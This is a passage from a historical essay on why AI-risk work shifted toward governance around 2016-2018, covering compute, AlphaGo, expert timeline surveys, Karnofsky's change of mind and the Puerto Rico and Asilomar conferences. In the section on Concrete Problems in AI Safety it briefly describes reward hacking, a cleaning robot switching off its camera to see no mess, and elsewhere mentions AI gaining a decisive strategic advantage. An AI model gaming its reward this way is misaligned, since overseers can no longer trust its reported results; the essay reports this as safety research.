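The compute version of the explanation cannot account for the start of the turn. Dafoe's group began in 2016, and he drafted the agenda in July 2017, ten months before *AI and Compute* was published. He could have learned of OpenAI's private reassessment before writing the draft, but it came too late to explain why the group was founded. Compute may still help explain why governance work grew after 2018.

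### What Karnofsky and Dafoe relied on

If compute had been an important reason for the largest funder's move into this area, Karnofsky's two long posts of May 2016 should mention it. In the post that makes the case for AI risk as a philanthropic priority, Karnofsky made no argument from compute. He worried that a few conceptual breakthroughs might turn out to have very general applications, so that AI would improve faster than society could adapt. He also mentioned a race between "institutions" but didn't say what they would need to win it.

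In the background post, Karnofsky called past improvements in hardware a key factor in making deep learning usable. He described two views of what future progress would require. On one view, the brain uses a different method for each kind of thinking, and researchers will need very many specialised insights. On the other, the brain applies a small set of methods over and over, and a few general techniques could bring rapid progress almost everywhere. He thought the evidence was compatible with both, and wrote that there was a live possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

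He used hardware as evidence in almost the opposite way from the later compute argument. He said AlphaGo's result might be less surprising than it looked because of the large investment and hardware behind it. He also thought estimates of when affordable computers would match the human brain's processing power were of very limited use for forecasting what AI would be able to do. He used even the list of rich laboratories differently, to support his suspicion that experts who gave off-the-cuff forecasts were extrapolating from years when the field had far less money.

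Karnofsky said he had once thought that the methods behind transformative AI would be so unlike current ones that early technical work would be wasted. He gave up this view partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and partly because conversations had persuaded him that there were technical problems worth working on. His reasons didn't include a change of view about who would build the technology. The best contemporary evidence about the most important funder therefore points to new beliefs about timelines and tractability (how much extra effort could be expected to help).

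Dafoe's agenda is a harder case, because he had certainly met the compute argument. He especially thanked Amodei for comments and related work, and he cited both *AI and Compute* and Hwang. He also put compute first in a list of probable key inputs to AI progress, followed by talent, data, insight and money. But he did not base the case for governance on compute. To illustrate the problem, he imagined a leading laboratory that expects a big push of 6 to 24 months to produce techniques with superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion. This scenario assumes large laboratories and some warning time, and what the laboratory still lacks is a technique.

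Dafoe also left out compute, which a later reader would expect, when he explained his fear that a few firms might capture most of the value from AI. He cited the advantages of scale, the clustering of companies in places like Silicon Valley, and a loop in which better AI attracts customers, whose data then improve the AI. He mentioned the high fixed cost of developing AI services, but not the price or scarcity of chips.

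Dafoe's discussion of international agreements is more telling. He described four kinds of institution, the strongest modelled on early proposals for an Atomic Development Authority, which would itself have controlled the dangerous materials, uranium and plutonium. Dafoe named no equivalent materials for AI, though anyone who thinks that compute decides the race would now name advanced chips.

Dafoe also thought AI looked less suited to international cooperation than other fields in several respects, including how easily anyone could verify compliance and how quickly a cheat could break out of an agreement. Both problems look more manageable under the compute argument, because data centres are hard to hide and slow to build. Dafoe hoped for "creative technical possibilities", and elsewhere in the agenda he suggested AI-enabled surveillance and cryptography as ways to monitor agreements. He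 mentioned compute only in passing in his discussion of security, as an asset that a state might restrict and an insecure one that an attacker could seize.

### What people had stopped assuming by 2019

By the end of the decade, people in the field had noticed that their arguments had changed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced the change from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He read the book's case as relying on a sudden jump in one AI system's abilities. Without the jump, a single system would struggle to gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate the world), and people might be able to solve alignment by trial and error. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts had since argued that misaligned AI could cause humans to lose control of the future even if progress was gradual. Others had moved to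 dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse and war between great powers.

Without a sudden jump in AI capability, more people have time to react, so a shift toward expecting gradual progress could help explain the turn to governance. But the dates again fit poorly, because the essays by Christiano and Grace that Dafoe cited on this question date from February 2018, seven months after his first draft. People may have held the view for years before publishing it, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued publicly against a sudden local takeoff in 2014. Still, working on governance may also have led some people to take gradual scenarios more seriously, since someone who spends a year on treaties and companies has a reason to give them more thought.

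A commenter on a copy of Adamczewski's summary objected that worries about arms races themselves depend on people expecting sudden progress, because the first mover's advantage would come from sudden progress. This objection fits the 2013 race model, in which the first AI is very powerful, but it fits Dafoe's account less well. He defined a technology race by large gains from relative advantage, and a country could gain a good deal from a lead in weapons or industry built up over ten years.

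The field had not settled on a replacement for the old argument either. Dafoe's first recommendation for an overview of governance was *Superintelligence*, and he pointed readers to its chapters on the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage as well as those on competing AI systems and strategy. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which a participant wrote after a Future of Life Institute conference, identifies at least six serious arguments for working on safety, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the others. A field with six arguments can add a new kind of work without anyone abandoning their earlier views, because it is enough for some members to give more weight to a possibility they had already accepted.

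### Is it easy to date the compute argument too early?

Compute has since become central to AI policy. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that need the closest attention. The documents give little support to the idea that the pioneers of governance foresaw this. Karnofsky wrote thousands of words on what drives AI progress in his background post, and he considered hardware trends before setting them aside. The lack of a compute argument there is fairly strong evidence that he did not have one. Hwang's complaint in 2018 suggests that Karnofsky was not unusual.

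The explanation is therefore safer if limited to large laboratories. By about 2015, several influential people expected such laboratories to lead AI development, which made governance look more practical. No document from the time has yet turned up in which someone gives this expectation as their reason for taking up governance.

The older expectation persists. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will not lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of algorithm, not yet invented, that learns more like the brain does. Once someone finds it, he thinks, a small group could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence very quickly and with modest hardware. He relies on much the same idea that Karnofsky had left open in 2016, that a fairly simple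 set of learning methods accounts for most of what the brain can do.

If Byrnes is right, counting chips would miss the most important project. The success of large laboratories does not refute him, because he accepts that they are ahead with current methods but denies that those methods are enough. He works on the technical problem of making brain-like AI safe, which is roughly what the explanation predicts for someone who believes a small team could build advanced AI. But he is also a physicist with an interest in neuroscience, and might have chosen that work anyway.

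## Public deep-learning results and shorter timelines

Between 2013 and 2016 DeepMind published two results that became famous well outside AI research. One program learned to play old video games on its own, and another beat one of the world's best Go players. According to the second explanation, such results persuaded people that advanced AI would arrive sooner than they had thought, which led some of them to move into governance. The results may also have contributed indirectly by getting governments interested in AI, which gave researchers someone to advise.

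### The Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., December 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program received the screen's pixels, the score and a list of possible moves, but no information about the rules.

The program used a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the future score it could expect after making move a in situation s. Correct estimates have to agree with each other from one moment to the next, so on average

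Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the points that the move earns, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later points count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for a move is 8. The move earns 1 point, and the best estimate for the next situation is 10. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. The estimate of 8 was too low by 2.9, and training adjusts the network to shrink that gap.

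The program began by moving at random and gradually relied more on its estimates, until only a tenth of its moves were random. DeepMind also stored the last million frames of play and trained the network on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order can make the estimates badly wrong.

The program used the same design and settings for every game, and it outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) announced a larger test in February 2015. The new version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games. It scored above 75 per cent on more than half of the games, on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall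 so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

Specialists were surprised mainly that the method worked at all. About twenty years earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had used a similar method to play backgammon at a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this with chess, Go and draughts were less successful, and according to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice made the program try more positions. Others showed that this kind of learning could become unstable when combined with neural networks, and most of the field went back to simpler models. The Atari program then made the approach work on dozens of games.

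### AlphaGo

Go has too many possible positions for a computer to analyse fully. In January 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that combined a search through possible moves with two kinds of neural network. A policy network selected a few promising moves to examine, and a value network estimated how good the resulting positions were. DeepMind trained these networks on games played by human experts and games the program played against itself.

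AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to nil. (Karnofsky reports eight wins out of ten, apparently because he included informal games.) It then beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, in a match played from 9 to 15 March 2016. Lee had expected to win, "at least this time".

AlphaGo, unlike the Atari program, succeeded earlier than some well-known forecasts had predicted. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, recalled a May 2014 *Wired* article in which the creators of Crazy Stone, then the best Go program, guessed that a computer would need another ten years to beat a top player. *Wired* warned that even this might be too optimistic. AlphaGo beat Lee 22 months after the article appeared. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, a games specialist wrote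 that he had been telling people to expect a program of world-champion standard in about 2035. He had a good record, having bet £500 in 1968 that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years. Just before the Seoul match, CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that AI researchers had not expected AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan for another ten years or so.

People who followed computer Go closely may have been less surprised. In November 2015, researchers at Facebook published a paper on a Go program that also used a neural network. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* concluded from the paper that humans might be about to lose their mastery of the game. The earlier forecasters may also have assumed that nobody would spend as much on Go as Google did, which fits Karnofsky's doubts about how surprising the result was.

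### Karnofsky's 10 per cent

Karnofsky published his estimate on 6 May 2016, less than two months after the match. He gave transformative AI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1 per cent. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells at most a 5 per cent chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

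Karnofsky's main evidence was a long series of conversations with three friends who worked in machine learning, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other young researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that humans can do and AI systems could not. It was not clear that the list was very long. Several of the problems looked as if they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's guesses pointed to a chance of 10 per cent or more. Karnofsky admitted that his advisers were junior and not a representative sample.

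Public results had a supporting role. He first listed results in image and speech recognition. In a standard test of labelling photographs, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below the 5.1 per cent of a trained human. He listed Go third, and later the Atari program as one of several signs that deep learning could be widely useful.

The order of events also limits what AlphaGo can explain here. Karnofsky wrote that he had spent a fair amount of time on the question over the previous year, so he started well before the match. He also said that without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. But the estimate raised the priority of the whole subject and gave no particular reason to prefer governance to technical research.

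### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed AI researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The timing was almost ideal for finding out whether AlphaGo had changed what researchers in general expected. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

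Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. Such averages are sensitive to a minority of respondents. If one respondent in ten is certain that high-level machine intelligence will arrive within 9 years and the other nine are certain that it will not, the average is still 10 per cent.

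The answers also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Some were asked about machines that could do every task, while others were asked about particular jobs and then about the automation of all jobs. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

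| Event | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 15 | 40 | 1% | 10% |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 25 | 50 | 0% | 1% |
| Machines can do every job | 50 | 90 | 0% | 0.01% |

Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every job, and rated the former a thousand times as likely within 20 years.

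These figures give little support to the idea that AlphaGo brought forecasts forward. When AI Impacts used the wording of earlier surveys, the median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2057, compared with 2035 to 2050 in those surveys. Part of the difference is due to AI Impacts' stricter definition. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The two surveys also had different respondents. These differences could hide a large shift toward earlier dates, but the published medians do not show one.

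Researchers had noticed that progress was speeding up. Sixty-seven per cent said it was faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10 per cent said it was faster in the first. The median career was six years, so for a typical respondent the second half began in about 2013. But they seem to have considered AlphaGo a rather inefficient learner. According to the survey, it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Respondents' median estimate was that it would take nearly 18 years before a program could beat the best players after only as many games as a human plays.

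Karnofsky's estimate looks ordinary next to these answers. The typical researcher who gave a probability for 20 years also said 10 per cent, and for a more demanding kind of AI than Karnofsky had in mind. So the most influential funder could make AI risk a priority without unusually short timelines, as long as he thought a 10 per cent chance was enough to act on.

### Allan Dafoe's change of subject

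The best individual example supporting this explanation is Allan Dafoe, one of the survey's co-authors. Before 2016, he worked at Yale on peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him why interest in AI strategy had grown. Dafoe said that both *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo had a great effect on public awareness, and added that AlphaGo was "a bit of my history of how I came online".

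That is a brief recollection, but he volunteered it and it fits the dates. The group at Yale began in 2016. The first replies to the survey came in seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, and the survey's designers had to interview researchers and run pilot studies before that. If Dafoe was involved from the beginning, he was probably working on AI before the match in Seoul, though DeepMind's announcement in January could still have drawn him in.

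AlphaGo may explain when Dafoe changed subject, but his earlier career helps explain why he chose governance. When he returned to the podcast years later, 80,000 Hours introduced him as a former academic who had studied great-power conflict and technological determinism, the idea that technology largely drives how societies develop. A political scientist with those interests who starts to worry about AI will probably study states and treaties, while a mathematician will probably try to prove theorems about safe design.

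Dafoe also thought that AI strategy grew for the same reasons as interest in AI safety, but about two years later. He suggested that AI researchers saw the problem first because social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology. At the Asilomar conference in January 2017, several participants remarked that strategy was where safety had been two years before. On this account, the same result could lead a machine-learning researcher to work on alignment in 2014 and a political scientist to work on governance in 2016.

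In public, Dafoe used short timelines as one argument among several. At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, he said research on AI "grand strategy" was urgent because superhuman AI in strategically important areas was likely within several decades, and some experts thought within two decades. But he also gave Wiblin an argument that didn't depend on forecasts of human-level AI, which was that existing AI could cause extreme harm with only more data, sensors and computing power. One of his examples was satellite and undersea surveillance that reveals where most missile submarines are, which would undermine the nuclear deterrent.

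### Governments start to pay attention

The White House published a report on the future of AI in October 2016, after a series of public workshops that spring and summer. It dealt mostly with matters such as jobs, fairness, driverless cars and research funding. In July 2017, China's State Council issued a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Both documents had causes besides AlphaGo. Companies were investing heavily in AI, the technology had obvious military uses, and officials were worried about jobs. AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, two months before the Chinese plan appeared. That is very little time to write a national strategy, so officials had presumably begun before that match, though not necessarily before the earlier one in Seoul.

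The 2013 race model and the calls by Musk and Altman show that people worried about AI risk were ahead of governments on some ideas. The White House report described the intelligence explosion but concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI-risk groups were leading the government's work. They had some influence on which ideas officials had heard of, but much less on government decisions.

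In other respects the groups followed the attention of journalists and officials. Dafoe's 2017 slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, included one headed "Massive Media Reaction" and another headed "National Strategies". The second showed the cover of a draft American study, dated February 2017, on how Chinese investors gained access to advanced technology in the United States. Dafoe was using this attention to persuade an audience that governance deserved research.

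Government attention also created problems for governance researchers to work on. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and the remark spread worldwide. Dafoe told Wiblin that Putin had apparently improvised it while commenting on children's science projects, and had gone on to say that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But a country may race just because it believes its rivals are racing. Dafoe concluded that people should be careful about how they discuss an AI arms race, because the discussion could help start one.

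Neither government document can explain why the Yale group began. China's plan came out in the same month as the first draft of Dafoe's agenda, and the White House report appeared months after he helped survey AI researchers. Official interest more plausibly explains later growth, since a centre such as CSET is much more useful if people in Washington want to read about AI.

### Why would shorter timelines favour governance?

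Suppose that a project helps only if it is finished before advanced AI arrives, and that advanced AI has the same chance h of arriving each year. A project that takes L years then has a probability of (1 − h)^L of being ready in time. If h is 1 per cent, a 5-year project has a 95 per cent chance and a 20-year project an 82 per cent chance. If h rises to 5 per cent, their chances fall to 77 and 36 per cent. (These values of h are only for illustration.)

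Shorter timelines therefore favour quick projects over slow ones, but they do not favour governance over technical research, because both include quick and slow projects. Engineers can study the failures of existing systems now, while a mathematical theory of safe AI may take decades. In governance, a treaty may take decades, but a company can change its publication policy in a month. Dafoe's slides ranged from planning what to do if someone made a decisive breakthrough "tomorrow" to designing the constitution of a global governance body.

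People may choose governance because they fear technical work will come too late or, as in Dafoe's case, because of the skills they already have. In the year of AlphaGo's victory, most of the new money still went to technical research. Yudkowsky wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) while the match was still going on, yet MIRI stayed with technical research.

AlphaGo also came too late to start the turn toward governance, because the Future of Life Institute had already awarded money for AI strategy research in 2015. AlphaGo can explain why particular people, above all Dafoe, joined this work, but not why the work had already begun.

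### Had insiders already changed their minds by 2014?

A defender of the explanation can reply that people who knew the field could have seen where it was heading without AlphaGo, two years before the public did. The first Atari paper came out in December 2013, and Google bought DeepMind the following month.

Altman's post provides some support for this explanation, since it has a footnote about video games and he published it less than two weeks after DeepMind announced its results on 49 games. Dafoe's two-year lag also fits, because it implies that whatever drew people to AI safety was already doing so by about 2014.

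But a cause in 2014 is still too late, because the race model and Amodei's remark about a future Google system both date from October 2013, two months before the first Atari paper. The 2012 leap in image recognition is early enough, but citing it reduces the explanation to little more than people noticing that AI was improving. Karnofsky, whose change of priorities mattered most, did most of his investigation in 2015 and early 2016, and the Atari result he cited was from 2015.

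DeepMind's sale also supports two explanations. The price suggested that Google expected useful results fairly soon, and it suggested that large companies would be the ones to build advanced AI. Someone who took up governance after the sale could have been responding to either. To tell which, we would need a letter or memo from 2014 in which an insider explained whether the sale had changed their mind about when advanced AI would arrive or about who would build it.

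## The search for mainstream credibility

Around 2010, concern about advanced AI had little credibility. Holden Karnofsky later recalled that all sorts of people he spoke to saw MIRI's views as "wacky" and "silly". According to the credibility explanation, people who wanted to be taken more seriously took up subjects that respectable professions already studied, such as liability, unemployment and arms control. Law, economics and international relations had journals, university departments and contacts in government. Someone who discussed AI in their terms could expect more attention than someone who presented a thought experiment about paperclips.

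Credibility could have mattered in two ways. People may have chosen governance work because it sounded more serious than the alternatives. Or respected people may have come to take the risk seriously for other reasons, which made it easier to work on any part of the problem, including governance. The evidence for the second explanation is much better.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

The most detailed account of how AI risk gained credibility comes from Karnofsky (2016), who directed the largest funder's work on it. On 6 September 2016 he summarised how he had gone from sceptic to advocate in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and he gave the details in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

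Karnofsky first came across MIRI's argument in 2007. He could follow the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at who endorsed it and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

By 2012 Karnofsky had a guess at the main counterargument to MIRI's position. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts on the world to reach a goal, but engineers might prefer to build a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves a person to act on it. His friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive, and no MIRI supporter he talked to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely.

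He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, but didn't necessarily have a reason to dismiss the risk. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

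Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead the book got a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

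If the points were new to them, their earlier silence meant little, because people can't have a rebuttal to an argument they have never heard. Once the book had made them consider the argument, the absence of a good rebuttal was much stronger evidence. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that no mainstream field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, since the problem mixed technical and social questions and belonged to no particular branch of computer science.

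This is a recollection, but he wrote it less than two years after the conference, it includes a statement dated 2014, and it makes his earlier judgement look poor. He had other reasons too. He learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

So the subject's new standing did influence the largest funder, by changing his beliefs about alignment, which is a technical problem. That change gave him no special reason to fund governance. The experience also made him give less weight to standing, and he wrote that in future he would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument.

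### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people worried about long-term risk in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders, Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the members of the scientific organising committee. FLI kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing another person's talk without permission, so that people would speak candidly.

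After a morning of overview talks, the conference had four three-hour sessions.

| Session | Questions | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | How can society gain from AI while limiting harm to workers? | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Human-level AI | Will it happen, when, and by what route? | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Intelligence explosion | What would the likely outcomes be, and what would improve them? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
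| Law and ethics | Who is liable when an autonomous system fails? How should the law treat military and financial systems? | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck |

Two of the event's four sessions were on economics and law, which fits the credibility explanation well. Google's general counsel sat on the law panel and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion panel. It would have been hard to imagine them at the same event a few years earlier. But the announced questions for the economists and lawyers concerned jobs, driverless cars and liability. No session was about races between companies or countries, which were central to Allan Dafoe's later work. International relations came up mainly through military systems, which were one item in the law session.

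### The open letter and its research priorities

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. By 11 January, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands of other people signed later. The list in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in deep learning. It also includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Oren Etzioni, who became a prominent critic of worries about superintelligence.

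They could all sign the letter because its requests were so modest. Its main points were that AI's potential benefits were huge, that research should also aim at avoiding "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "regulation". Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

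People in the field noticed who had signed the letter. When it reached LessWrong, the forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered, a commenter on *Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* remarked on how many prestigious people had signed.

Some signatories held stronger views than the letter expressed. Musk, for example, signed it less than three months after his remark at MIT about regulatory oversight. The letter could contain only what both Yudkowsky and LeCun would sign, so the difference doesn't show that Musk or anyone else was hiding an opinion.

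The letter came with a longer document on research priorities, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out in full. They divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covers the following:

- Economics includes forecasting which jobs machines will take over, and studying policies such as a basic income.
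- Law and ethics includes liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists.
- Computer science includes verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (checking that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave badly anyway), security against attackers, and human control once the system is running.

The document's long-term section has only the four computer-science headings. A reader looking for work on superhuman AI risk would find mathematics and engineering there, but nothing for a political scientist. The document also covers law and economics, but does not apply them to long-term safety.

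In their short-term section, Russell and colleagues asked which AI policies deserved study and how to judge them. Their criteria included whether compliance with a rule could be verified and enforced, and whether the rule would avoid stifling useful technology. Dafoe later asked some of the same questions about agreements on advanced AI. But the wish to look respectable gave no obvious reason to extend those questions to advanced AI, since driverless cars were a safer topic.

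Russell and colleagues were evidently concerned about how they came across. They wrote that people had called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They also defended the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in January 2017 went further. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed the opinions in published reports on AI into a list of draft principles, then surveyed the attendees and revised the list before the meeting. Small groups at the conference rewrote the list, sometimes producing several versions of the same principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. At least 90 per cent of participants supported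 each of the 23 principles on the final list.

Several of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with subjects that governance research later took up. The fifth is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The 22nd is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The last is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Races between developers had no session of their own in Puerto Rico, but nearly everyone at Asilomar was willing to endorse a principle about them. That month Hassabis warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening", and Dafoe later quoted the remark on a slide.

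None of the principles calls for government regulation of AI. One includes a research question about how to update legal systems to keep pace with AI, and the third calls only for a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers. The selection method helps to explain this. A proposal needed the support of 90 per cent of the participants, so a little over a tenth of them could block it. If 85 out of 100 participants had wanted a licensing law, the final list would have been the same as if nobody had wanted one.

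Even a signature did not always indicate strong support. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might come very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

In *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the California Legislature expressed support for all 23 Asilomar principles, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed by then. This endorsement came six years after the Asilomar conference, much too late to have drawn anyone into governance before 2018.

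### Credibility through machine learning

People who wanted AI researchers to respect them did not need to work on governance. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues presented accident risk as a set of ordinary engineering problems. They wrote that there was no need to invoke extreme scenarios such as a misdirected superintelligence, and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their example was a robot that cleans an office.

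- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask someone about every object before throwing it away, so it has to guess from a few answers.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
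- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Each problem came with possible approaches and their likely difficulties. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could subtract points in proportion to d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. But the robot would then resist every change to the room, including those that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance if the robot is holding a heavy box.

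Bostrom's paperclip machine is an example of side effects on a very large scale. Amodei made this point that August in a conversation with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, recorded in Conn's *Transcript* (2016). He said that if an AI system more powerful than humans had these problems, the result would be some of the scenarios that Bostrom describes. He called his difference with people such as Bostrom "more tactical", because he wanted problems that he could test on real systems.

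By Amodei's own account, the approach worked. The press wrote about serious engineers at Google instead of the Terminator. Etzioni told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the vagueness of long-term risk, and that the paper had given them problems a researcher could write a paper about.

Calling this only a matter of presentation would be unfair. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, July 2017) reports Amodei's view that the research most valuable for safety was also valuable for solving present-day problems. Someone who believes that would choose these problems even with no critics to win over. But the paper weakens the claim that a wish for credibility led people to governance, because machine learning was the easier way to gain credibility among AI researchers, whose approval mattered a great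 deal to FLI and Karnofsky.

### The fear of a backlash

People who talked about regulation could even lose the approval of AI researchers. In May 2016 Karnofsky worried that publicity would bring on premature regulation, and said that researchers who opposed such regulation might then "become hostile to the idea of discussing potential risks". He thought publicity had already contributed somewhat to inaccurate coverage.

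To find out what researchers thought, Open Philanthropy had spent the couple of months before the post approaching people it didn't know well, with a particular effort to reach sceptics. By then it had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies.

Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers he talked to had not spent much time on the question, and those with opinions mostly seemed to support his views and goals. A couple were highly sceptical. A few well-known researchers who he thought might also be highly sceptical declined to talk to him.

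If "a couple" means two, 8 per cent of the 25 people Open Philanthropy had talked to were highly sceptical. If the ten others it had approached but not yet talked to were all highly sceptical too, the share would be 12 out of 35, or 34 per cent. The true share is probably well below that, since some of the ten may just have been too busy to talk. However, the researchers who did talk may have understated their scepticism out of politeness to a funder that was considering grants in their field.

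The conversations show that by 2016 a funder could raise AI risk with most researchers without annoying them. They are much weaker evidence of researchers' views on regulation, because the plans Karnofsky discussed did not include any. A researcher happy to discuss accidents with him might still have objected to a licensing agency.

Long-term topics certainly met resistance in public. Ariel Conn of FLI watched all four of the White House's AI symposia that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Yet in describing their own work, they often brought up control, transparency and bias, which she considered relevant to advanced AI too. A speaker at one of those events would have found it easier to discuss biased software than an international treaty on superintelligence.

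### Why the early governance work was so mild

The wish for credibility explains the form early governance work took better than it explains why the work began. Karnofsky wrote about his fear of hostility at the time, as a reason for restraint, and the admission did not flatter him. He also wanted any work on regulation to be careful, independent analysis. This is nearly conclusive evidence that at least one very influential person preferred mild, research-led work partly to stay on good terms with AI researchers. He also doubted that regulation would help.

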